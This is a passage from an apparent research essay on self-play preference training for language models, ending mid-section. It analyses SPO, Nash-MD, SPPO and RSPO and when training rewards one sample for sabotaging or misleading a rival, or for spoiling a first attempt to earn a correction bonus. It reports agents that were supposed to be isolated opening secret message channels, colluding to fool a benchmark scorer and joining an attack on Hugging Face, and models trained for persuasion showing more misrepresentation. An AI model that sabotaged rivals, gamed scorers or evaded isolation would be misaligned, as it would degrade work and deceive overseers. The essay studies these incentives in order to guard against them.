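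If the policy must write response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2, it can write response 1 two thirds of the time and response 2 one third of the time, for an average score of 0.73. It can also write response 3 every time, for a score of 0.69. The mixed policy scores higher, but response 3 beats it 50.5% of the time. This can happen because a very high score counts in full toward the average but can't raise a win rate above 100%.

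The constraint looks artificial, but a strong penalty for leaving a reference model can have a similar effect. It also makes the better policy depend on the opponent again. The steady policy does better against an opponent that always writes response 1, winning 66.7% of the time instead of the mixed policy's 63.3%, while the mixed policy does better against one that always writes response 2, winning 23.3% instead of 18.2%.

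The earlier result, that no opponent can give a better response a lower win rate than a worse one, applies only to individual responses. When the choice is between constrained policies, the opponent's strength can change the ranking. Even then, the policy gets no reward for response 1 being weak, and has to accept that weakness in order to write response 2.

### One policy playing both sides

Training two policies against each other is a straightforward way to find the equilibrium, but Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy against itself is enough. They call this method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

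The proof starts with two identical policies that use the same learning algorithm. Swapping the two responses in a comparison swaps the win probabilities, so both policies get the same rewards in the first round and make the same update. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the policies stay identical. Developers can therefore store one policy and reward each response with its win rate against that policy's own samples.

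The method needs a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more reward the best fixed response would have earned than the policy did against the same sequence of opponents, and a no-regret algorithm brings the average regret towards zero. In self-play, the policy's win rate is one half in every round. If its average regret is small, no fixed response would win much more than half its comparisons with the policies from those rounds, so the average of those policies is an approximate equilibrium.

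Weakening the opponent wouldn't reduce regret. A policy that wrote only gibberish would win half the time against itself, but a fixed good answer would have beaten it in nearly every round, so the policy's regret would be close to the maximum.

For language models, the idealised SPO update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. With cyclic preferences, the current policy may not converge, even though the average policy over the updates does. If the current policy mostly writes C, the update favours B. Once B is common, the update favours A, and then C again. In the 70% cycle, each step moves an uneven policy slightly further from the even mixture, as measured by KL divergence.

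One of Swamy and colleagues' robot experiments shows this circling. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface. A path lost to any path that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of its endpoint, and within a slice, the path that ended further from the centre won. During training, the robot's endpoints moved round a circle of radius 10 because each new policy moved ahead of the previous one. On average, the endpoints covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires.

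In a simpler test with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a continuously updated reward model usually ended at a single option. When preferences came from one underlying reward, SPO learned about as fast as the reward-model method or faster. When some of the judgements were flipped at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward-model method on some tasks. A reward model averages out such errors, and the version of SPO tested had no learned model to do that.

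The practical version of SPO keeps a queue of recent trajectories, usually 10 to 100. Each new trajectory's reward is its win rate against the queue, and it then replaces the oldest entry. The opponent is therefore a mixture of recent policies, and a trajectory's reward is already fixed by the time it serves as an opponent for others. Swamy and colleagues point out that this works only when every attempt is at the same task. A language model needs several responses to each prompt, because an old response to one prompt is not a useful opponent for a new response to a different prompt.

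### Adding the reference model to the opponent

Averaging past policies is awkward for language models because developers would have to store many large networks. Munos and colleagues wanted a method whose current policy converges. They first include the usual penalty for deviating from the reference model in each player's payoff and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

The formula also increases each player's payoff with the other player's distance from the reference model. This keeps the sum of the payoffs at one and doesn't change either player's best response, since neither controls the other's distance.

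Their algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), repeats three steps:

1. Build the opponent as a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−α) × π_ref(y)^α.
2. Find each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × its win rate), then rescale. The result is the new policy.

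The reference model's share α is the step size η times the penalty coefficient β. Suppose the current policy writes the good response 90% of the time and the reference model writes it 50% of the time. The opponent then writes it 87% of the time with α = 0.125 and 75% with α = 0.5. So if the reference model is worse than the current policy, the opponent is a weakened copy of that policy.

Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T steps. The proof applies to a policy represented as a table of probabilities, not a neural network. With the settings they used for language models, β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5, which is too loose to be informative.

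The version for language models samples one response from the policy and a rival from the mixture. To sample the mixture, the code averages the two models' raw scores for each next token, which only approximates a mixture over whole responses. It then updates the policy along

$$\nabla \log \pi(y)\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

A second algorithm, Nash-EMA, builds the opponent from an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. This too is an approximation, because averaging weights isn't the same as mixing the policies those weights define.

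### What the stop-gradient prevents

Both algorithms build the opponent partly from the weights they are training, and both apply a stop-gradient to it. In ordinary self-play, differentiating through both sides would cancel the update, because the policy's win rate against itself is always one half. With a mixed opponent, the win rate can move away from one half, and differentiating through both sides would be worse than cancelling the update.

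The example with two responses shows this when the reference model writes each response half the time, α = 0.5, and there is no penalty. These figures come from direct calculation.

| Policy's good responses | Opponent's good responses | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 63% | 52.7% |
| 89% | 74% | 53.5% |
| 99% | 91% | 51.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

With the stop-gradient, the update treats the opponent as fixed, so it always pushes the policy towards more good responses. Without it, training would maximise the last column and stop at about 89% good responses, because any further improvement to the policy would improve the opponent more than the policy. The remaining 11% or so would stay bad because those responses keep the opponent weaker. Nash-MD avoids this incentive only because the code leaves the policy's effect on the mixture out of the gradient.

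### Does a weaker opponent train a better policy?

Munos and colleagues tested different values of α on summarising Reddit posts. Every policy in this comparison trained for 10,000 steps with the same penalty and 3-billion-parameter preference model. PaLM 2 judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model (also the reference), the self-play policy, and a policy trained on a reward model.

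| Reference model's share α | Beats starting model | Beats self-play policy | Beats reward-model policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (frozen reference) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

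A small share of the reference model may help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the 59.2% figure, because a share of 0.25 did worse than the values on either side of it. Sampling of summaries gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, and differences between training runs would add to that. The harm from a large share is much clearer, since the policy trained only against the frozen reference lost to every other trained policy.

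It also did worse than the others against the reference itself, even though the reference was its only training opponent. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted by exploiting quirks of the preference model in comparisons with that opponent. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. On the training preference model, with the penalty included, it scored 93.3% against the reference, while the self-play policy scored 98.1%. A policy that had overfitted to this objective should have scored highest on it.

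The flat signal from a weak opponent, described earlier, seems a better explanation, because a policy that beats the reference nearly every time gains little reward by improving further. Munos and colleagues didn't test this directly. They also used the same learning rate and number of steps for all these runs, so a longer run against the reference might have narrowed the gap.

Nash-EMA's older opponents didn't help either. Its two final policies won 44.5% and 36.2% of their comparisons with the self-play policy, and the version with the slower-moving average did worse. Using the averaged weights as the final policy raised these figures to 46.4% and 48.8%.

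### Fixed opponents that improve each round

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the previous round's policy as the opponent. Their method is called SPPO, and despite the similar name it is separate from SPO. At the start of each round, the current policy writes K responses to every prompt. A preference model compares them, and each response's estimated win rate is its average result against all K, counting a half-win against itself. Training then minimises

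$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\right)^2$$

where π_t is the policy that wrote the responses. A response that wins more than half the time gets a positive target and should become more likely. One that wins less than half the time should become less likely.

With five responses, replacing an evenly matched rival with gibberish raises the estimated win rate of every other response by about 0.1. The gibberish's own estimated win rate is low, so its target is negative. The code calculates all the estimates before training starts, and no gradient flows through the choice of rivals.

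Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so a response that wins 80% of the time should gain 300 in log-probability. Few responses could reach this target, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. In practice, the loss therefore mainly pushes each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half, much like the policy-gradient updates described earlier.

They ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct with a small preference model, PairRM, as the judge. In each round they sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The starting model scored 17.1%.

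| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% |

This benchmark compares every round's policy with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers, so it can detect a fall in quality that a policy's win rate against itself would not show. SPPO's score kept rising. PairRM also preferred each round's policy to the previous one, so by that measure SPPO's opponents were getting stronger. SPPO scored about the same when win rates were estimated from two responses instead of five, reaching 28.3% after the third round.

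The gains were not uniform, though. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.8 by the second round, then fell to 66.4. PairRM also preferred the third-round IPO model to SPPO's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards longer answers, which is a fault in the judge, not evidence that weak opponents helped IPO.

### Keeping the reference without weakening the opponent

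SPPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original reference model, so several rounds of training can lead the policy to produce text that the preference model scores inaccurately. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty directly to the SPPO loss to keep the trained policy near the reference. The opponent is still the current policy at full strength.

The current policy, not just the average over rounds, provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof assumes that responses are sampled from the current policy and that the step size is small enough relative to the penalty. The penalty must also be curved enough to have a single lowest point and to pull the policy back more strongly the further it moves from that point. This pull can stop the policy from cycling even without a weaker opponent.

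On the same length-adjusted benchmark, the penalty raised SPPO's score from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gain for a Gemma model was smaller, from 50.5% to 51.8%. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty. The usual KL penalty raised the unadjusted win rate. Reversing the two policies in the KL formula penalises the policy for dropping responses that the reference would write, and this made the answers shorter. A combination of the two worked best for Mistral-7B.

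Nash-MD uses the reference model in both the penalty and the opponent. RSPO uses it only in the penalty, so a policy can benefit from staying near the reference without facing a weaker opponent. Mixing a small share of the reference into the opponent might still help, but the effect may depend on the task and the penalty.

### Risk-sensitive rewards

Developers could also reward a function of the win probability P instead of P itself. Rewarding √P would make training risk-averse, because a narrow win would earn most of what a certain win does. Rewarding P² would make it risk-seeking, because lopsided wins would earn disproportionately more.

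The two rewards in a comparison would then no longer add up to a constant. Suppose a policy plays itself and writes the good response, with a score of 1, as often as the bad one, with a score of 0. Its average squared reward is 0.277, compared with 0.25 if it wrote only good responses. An update that shared credit between both responses would therefore favour keeping some bad ones. With the square root, the average is highest when all the responses have the same score, whether good or bad, so shared credit would favour responses of equal quality.

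An update that credits only the sampled response still favours the good one in both cases, because squaring the win probabilities or taking their square roots doesn't change their order.

### Is a leader paid for its effect on the follower?

In the games so far, neither player takes account of how the other will react. A leader–follower game changes this. The leader commits to a policy, the follower trains against it, and the leader receives its win rate after the follower has adapted. If θ is the leader's weights and φ(θ) is the follower's reply, the leader's gradient is

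$$\partial_1 J + \partial_2 J \cdot \frac{d\varphi}{d\theta}$$

The second term rewards the leader for its influence on the follower. In a pure win-rate game, this term is normally zero once the follower has found its best reply. The follower has already minimized the leader's win rate, so a small change in the follower's policy doesn't affect that win rate to first order. If the best reply is a single response, a small change in the leader's policy usually doesn't change it. The leader then faces the maximin problem from the start of this section, and its best policy is again the equilibrium.

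The term can matter if the follower has a penalty that doesn't enter the leader's payoff. Suppose that in the 70% cycle the follower has a penalty coefficient of 0.3 and a reference model that writes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, while the leader has no penalty.

| Leader writes | Follower's A | Follower's B | Follower's C | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only B | 28% | 14% | 58% | 56.1% |
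| B 80%, C 20% | 20% | 16% | 64% | 57.2% |

If the leader always writes B, the follower moves towards A, which beats B. If the leader sometimes writes C instead, A becomes less attractive to the follower, so the follower stays closer to its reference model and keeps writing responses that B beats. C wins less often than B against both versions of the follower, so a leader that treated the follower as fixed would never write C.

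Aghajohari and colleagues' agent had a similar incentive when it trained against the detective. Nash-MD, SPO, SPPO and RSPO create no such incentive, because each update treats the opponent as fixed.

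## By what routes could one sample make another worse?

The results so far assumed that one response cannot change the other or how a judge reads it. If a response can use its text or actions to make the other worse, or to make it look worse to the judge, the earlier safeguards stop working.

Suppose a response with score r can also take d points off any rival it meets. Under Bradley–Terry, its chance of winning becomes

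$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) + d(y) - r(y') - d(y')\big)$$

Under a Bradley–Terry reward, lowering the rival's score by a point helps a response as much as raising its own score by a point. A response that gives up 0.2 points of its own quality to lower its rival's score by 0.5 beats an otherwise equal rival 57.4% of the time, so the update reinforces it. Once every response does the same, the win rate returns to 50%. Every response is then 0.2 points worse if only the judge's scores were affected, or 0.7 points worse if the rival's actual quality fell too.

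Neither a stop-gradient nor own-result credit prevents this. Both block only rewards through ∂₂J, the rival's part of the gradient. Here the sample itself causes the damage, so the reward for it appears in ∂₁J, which both methods still use.

### Sabotage in human tournaments

The economist Edward Lazear studied the same problem among employees in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). In his model, workers compete for a prize and can work harder or sabotage each other. A worker's output is their own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck. A bigger gap between the winner's and the loser's pay increases both effort and sabotage, which gives firms a reason to keep pay fairly equal.

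A simple version has two workers and a pay gap S between winner and loser. One extra unit of relative output raises the chance of winning by g. Effort e costs a worker e²/2, and sabotage s costs ks²/2. Each worker then chooses e = gS and s = gS/k, so average output is gS(1 − 1/k). If sabotage costs four times as much as effort, the workers undo a quarter of each other's effort. If the two cost the same, a bigger pay gap adds nothing to output.

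Laboratory experiments support the main prediction. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch ran repeated tournaments in which participants chose how much effort and how much sabotage to pay for. Both rose with the pay gap between winners and losers, and participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had participants do real work, preparing letters and envelopes, and in some sessions also assess each other's output. The tournament increased effort only when participants could not mark each other down. When they could, they marked each other down more in tournaments than under piece rates, and they worked less because they expected this.

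Sampled responses meet Lazear's condition on pay, because one response's gain in win rate is another's loss. Normally a response has no access to its rival, so it can't make it worse. The responses come from the same weights, while Lazear's workers have separate interests, but sharing weights doesn't prevent sabotage once a response can affect its rival. The update credits each sample for its own win, so it reinforces sabotage that helps a sample win, and the shared weights make later samples on both sides more likely to do it.

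### Writing both responses in one context

The most direct route is to have the model write both responses in one output and reward the output as a whole. Suppose the reward is the chance that a judge prefers the first response, the contender, to the second, the foil. This is the earlier case of shared credit with marked roles. With the same good and bad responses (scores 1 and 0), the model learns to write good contenders and bad foils, and the contender wins 73.1% of the time.

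A worse foil would earn more reward, since a good contender beats gibberish scored at −5 about 99.8% of the time. The penalty for diverging from the reference model may still keep gibberish rare if its weight, β, is large enough. Suppose the contender is always good and the reference model writes gibberish for one in a million foils. With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio of gibberish to the bad response only about 14-fold, so gibberish stays very rare. With β = 0.01, almost every foil is gibberish.

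Crediting each response with its own result removes the reward for writing a bad foil, but the first response can still mislead the second, which has the first in its context. If a false hint in the first response cuts the second's chance of being good from 70% to 40%, the first response's win rate rises by 6.9 percentage points.

Something close to the contender-and-foil reward occurs when developers train models to correct themselves. The model answers a question, then tries again with its first attempt in view. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two attempts, and suppose the second also earns a bonus of α times the improvement. The total is

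$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

If α is 1, a correct first attempt adds nothing to the total. If α is 2, a correct first attempt lowers the total by one point, and the model gets the highest total by getting the first attempt wrong and then fixing it.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoided this by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward, so the first attempt got no share of any later bonus. The researchers also tried passing 80% of the later reward back to the first attempt, with α = 1. By the formula above, a correct first attempt then keeps a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the model would still lose reward by spoiling it. Training failed in a different way in that test, when the model stopped making corrections.

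There is some direct evidence that models find the exploit. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a model to give an answer, face a challenge, and then give a final answer. The training rewards correcting a flawed first answer, and the researchers say they have seen models exploit this in their own code by making the first answer worse. However, first-answer accuracy did not fall in the runs they report.

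Accuracy rose in every version, including one that did not reward the correction, so the check rules out an outright collapse but can't show that the incentive had no effect. The model copied the challenger's answer in 69% of cases without the reward for a good verdict and in 39% to 42% with it.

### Influencing a judge that reads both

A pairwise judge reads two responses together even if the model writes them separately, so one response could make the other look worse without changing its text. For example, the bread answer about starch might add that anyone who blames dry air is mistaken. The model can't see the other response when it writes this, but it gives the dry-air answer often enough for the remark to be useful.

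Here the remark is true and helps the reader, but the dry-air answer could just as easily warn against explanations that mention starch. A judge who knows the subject would reward the first warning and punish the second, while a judge who doesn't might reward both. Judging each pair in both orders removes position bias, but it wouldn't help because the warning works from either position.

Scoring responses one at a time doesn't automatically solve the problem. If a warning in one response lowers the judge's score for every rival by 0.5 points, the judge's picks are the same as if the warning had raised its own response's score by 0.5. A reward model fitted to those picks would learn to add 0.5 for the warning, even when no rival is present. To avoid this, the original judges would also have to assess responses separately.

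In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave responses features that language-model judges tend to like but that don't improve quality. These distractors flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% when the judges gave absolute scores. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also finds that pairwise comparison amplifies judges' biases, which can include a preference for long answers or an authoritative tone. It cites psychological studies in which people comparing options directly often focused on superficial features.

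These distractors make a response look better, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about responses that disparage a rival. But they show that a policy has more to gain from superficial tricks when the judge sees both responses. *The Comparative Trap* proposes having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them, which should also make it harder for one response to influence how the judge reads the other.

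Developers have a good reason to keep using pairwise judges, though. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored each response separately gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking the judge to compare the two responses almost always produced a winner and substantially improved its choices.

### Training messages to win an audience

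In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on direct competition for an audience. They gave each model a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and sampled two messages about it from that model. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read both messages and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, they fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice and discarded the other message. The second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

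The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged messages before and after the simpler training.

| Problem flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
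| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Most of the rates rose, but many of the changes are small. Each test covered 1,024 items, so Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from about 9 pitches to 15. Its win rate in sales rose by only 0.08 percentage points, so it is hard to say that the misrepresentation helped it win. The disinformation check flags any number that is missing from the source, whether or not the number is false.

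El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place instead of by biography. Populist language rose by 19% and sales misrepresentation by 18% relative to the untrained models, averaged over both models and both training methods. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The findings on populism and misrepresentation are therefore more robust than the other two.

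The gain in persuasiveness held up in the one case tested with real people, who preferred a trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

None of this shows that the models learned to attack the rival message. They didn't see that message, and none of the checks looked specifically for attacks on it. The sales check covers unfair methods of competition, but it groups them with deceptive claims. In one example, a trained model's campaign statement attacks a third party, "the radical progressive left", rather than the rival statement.

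In this setup, attacking an opponent could have improved a message's chance of winning. Both election messages described the same candidate, but the prompt told the simulated voters that two candidates were running, so a voter could have read a line about "my opponent" as a criticism of the person in the other message. Counting such lines before and after training would directly test whether models learn to disparage a rival they can't see.

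### Agents that share a server

Training increasingly involves agents that run code and use tools for hours. If agents in the same group share files, a server or a network, one can interfere with another's work while both are running. This harms the work itself, not just the judge's rating of it.

An incident in July 2026 showed that developers can't assume agents are isolated. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages through a software repository they all used. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

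METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a great deal of cooperation among agents. Many had impossible tasks and worked together to find a way to fool the benchmark's scorer. They warned newcomers away from information they thought would disqualify them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather evidence for the rest.

Contact with other agents harmed some agents, though none of these episodes shows an agent trying to lower another's score. Recruiters pressed agents with little budget left to volunteer for risky experiments, and some of these crashed or broke the volunteers' runs. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Another found that someone had changed a shared repository, and wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

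The agents also had no obvious reason to do that. They believed a scorer would check each agent's own transcript, so they had nothing to gain from another's failure and much to gain from a shared way to cheat. The incident is strong evidence that supposedly isolated agents can reach each other, but little evidence of how they would behave if their rewards depended on beating each other. METR reports OpenAI's statement that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so the problem isn't confined to evaluations. METR's investigation did not cover how training had shaped the agents' behaviour.

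Group-based training would reward an agent for making others fail, even without pairwise comparison. Suppose eight agents attempt the same task under GRPO, a program checks each result, and four pass. Each passing agent has an advantage of 1.00. If one of them makes the other three fail, its advantage rises to 2.65, even though its own result hasn't changed. If it instead shares its solution and all eight pass, its advantage falls to zero.

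Subtracting the group's mean reward was harmless earlier because a sample couldn't influence the other rewards in the group. When samples share a server, one can raise its own advantage by lowering the others' rewards, so GRPO and RLOO both reward sabotage and discourage help. A baseline from separate runs that the agent can't reach would remove this incentive.

An agent could do this kind of damage without sending a message or intending harm. A few days before the main incident, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the shared software repository. If an agent overloaded a server and made its groupmates time out, GRPO would reinforce that behavior just as it would reinforce deliberate sabotage.

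### Earlier turns in a conversation

In a conversation, a response can affect later comparisons. The policy's first reply becomes part of the prompt for the next turn, and the training code then draws two new responses that both have that reply in context.

If both new responses come from the current policy, a confusing first reply hurts them both alike, so each still wins half the time. Likewise, a helpful first reply gets no credit from the later comparison.

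This changes if an older, frozen policy writes the rival responses. Suppose that in an ordinary conversation the current policy writes good responses 80% of the time and the older one 70%, so the current policy wins 52.3% of its comparisons. Now suppose the first reply introduces an odd shorthand that the older policy handles badly. The current policy's share of good responses falls to 75% and the older policy's to 40%, so the current policy's win rate rises to 58.1%. If the code credits the first reply with later wins, it rewards the shorthand even though the current policy's responses have got worse.

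SPPO already trains against the previous round's policy, so the problem could arise if developers extended it to conversations and passed later rewards back to earlier turns. They could avoid it by rewarding each reply only for the result of its own comparison, but then replies would get no credit for helping later ones. Or they could have each policy hold a separate conversation and compare the two whole conversations, so that a confusing first reply would harm only the policy that wrote it.

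### Negotiating with a copy of oneself

Two players can influence each other most easily when they talk. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over a few books, hats and balls. Each player had different, private values for the items. After exchanging messages, each proposed how to divide the items, and both scored zero if their proposals didn't match.

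The researchers changed only the reward. Each player's reward was X + λY, where X was the player's own score and Y was the other player's. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, keeps its original mixed interests when λ is 0, and is strictly competitive when λ is −1, so that a point taken from the other player is worth as much as a point gained. In each of up to ten rounds, copies of the model played 500 games, and the model trained on the dialogues of players who scored above average.

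| Reward | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Both players' scores | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Under the strictly competitive reward, average scores in self-play are always zero, so they can't show whether the model has improved. Liao and colleagues therefore had the model from each round play 100 games against GPT-4. The models got better at reaching agreements with copies of themselves but did no better against GPT-4. Even the best models routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

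This is the closest of the three games to a win-rate reward, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Training on it produced neither a strong negotiator nor a saboteur that could exploit a different opponent. But a player can always avoid a loss by submitting a proposal that doesn't match, which leaves both players with zero, while a response in a pairwise comparison has no such option.

In the other two games, training made the messages more reliable. GPT-4 checked the messages for false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share with such problems fell from 27% to 6% when players kept their own scores, and from 24% to 4% when they shared them. Earlier work on the same game found that self-play increased deception.

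The measure combines lies with simple mistakes, and the untrained model made many mistakes, so the fall doesn't show that the model became more honest. Scores improved mostly because players completed more deals. When players kept their own scores, agreement in self-play rose from 6.8% to 96.4% of games. A player who confused its partner in these two games risked losing the deal and scoring nothing, so the reward discouraged making the other player worse.

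## Would a model that understood the comparison have a reason to weaken its other samples?

Updates reinforce winning responses whether or not the model understands how its training works. But a capable model might take into account that a judge will compare its response with another one it wrote. Whether that would give it a reason to weaken the other response, or to write a bad one itself, depends on its goals and which samples it cares about.

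### Which consequences can training respond to?

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that developers choose to reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on what an action causes in August, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and can be much shorter.

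What we call an episode can easily differ from the span over which training gives a model a reason to plan. As Carlsmith understands it, training a language model with the standard architecture also rewards early computation that helps with later predictions. It would therefore be a mistake to call each next-word prediction an episode and conclude that the model never has a reason to prepare for later words.

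In win-rate training, the natural unit is one response and its comparison with a rival. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in terms of an action's consequences. The model acts, and the action has an effect that changes a later gradient. A rival drawn in parallel isn't an effect of the sample, so it falls outside the episode even though the sample's update depends on how good the rival is. Training therefore can't penalize the sample for failing to weaken the rival.

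Training can therefore reward a sample for weakening another response only if the sample can affect that response and the sample's own update depends on the result.

| The other response | Can the sample affect it? | Does the sample's update depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival drawn in parallel | No | Yes |
| Response drawn after the next weight update | Yes | No |
| Rival written by an agent on the same server | Yes | Yes |

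The table applies to code that credits each sample only for its own comparison. Passing rewards from later comparisons back to the sample would change the second row.

### Does the boundary limit what a model wants?

A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Only events inside the episode can change the gradients, but they may still train the model to care about things outside it. Suppose developers had excellent interpretability tools and rewarded activation patterns that showed concern for next year. Every reward would arrive promptly, yet training would push the model towards a long-term aim.

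The reader suggests calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead, because the definition identifies what creates the incentive but not what the incentive favours. Milder versions of this pressure could be common, since they require only that models with some longer-term aim tend to do better on the episode.

Carlsmith concedes part of this in his post. He imagines a company that rewards its model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the highest-reward policy might be to aim at long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model towards this aim. He still calls it a beyond-episode goal, because only earlier events causally affect the gradients.

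The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the reader's point matters for how a model would treat its rivals. When the code draws samples in parallel, a model whose goal is to write a good answer behaves much like one whose goal is to beat the other answer, and training rewards both. Such training could produce a model with the goal of seeing its rivals fail, even though no update had ever rewarded it for making one fail. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only if the model later gained access to a rival.

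### A dilemma between successive episodes

Some learning algorithms also optimise across episodes when their designers don't expect it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

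| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm is supposed to maximize only the current reward, and an agent that did this would defect.

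Plain policy-gradient training almost always produced defectors, for the reason given in the earlier argument about baselines. A cooperative previous choice adds 1 to the current reward whatever the agent does now, and the agent can't see that choice when it acts. The extra reward therefore strengthens the updates for both cooperation and defection, and its effect cancels on average.

Carlsmith was unsure whether an agent that unexpectedly found itself in a good episode might reinforce whatever policy had got it there. In this test, a good start makes the update larger, but the update still applies to the current action, which is equally likely to benefit from the good start whether or not it is a defection.

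Adding population-based training often changed the result. After each round, the researchers replaced the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%, judging them by their reward on the round's final step. Large populations and short rounds produced more cooperation, because an agent that had recently cooperated with its future self scored better and was more likely to be copied.

Cooperation appeared even when each round lasted a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because it was correlated with current reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, which tends to raise its current reward.

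Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It sometimes makes the same mistake without selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In another set of five, which Carlsmith reprints, two agents did so.

The averages mislead the algorithm because agents tend to repeat their actions. If cooperation and defection each match the previous action 90% of the time, cooperation averages a reward of −0.1 and defection averages −0.4. Cooperation has the higher average whenever the repetition rate is above 75%, even though defecting always increases the current reward.

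Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation under population-based training by rotating agents through copies of the environment. One agent's cooperation then benefited the next agent to arrive, which might be competing with it for survival. Cooperation fell to near the level of ordinary training, though it still reached about 20% in some runs with ten agents and one-step rounds. Rotation worked poorly in their news recommendation simulation.

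These agents were extremely simple. The policy-gradient agent had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. The results are good evidence about the learning rules but weak evidence about the goals a large language model would develop.

### When today's sample is tomorrow's rival

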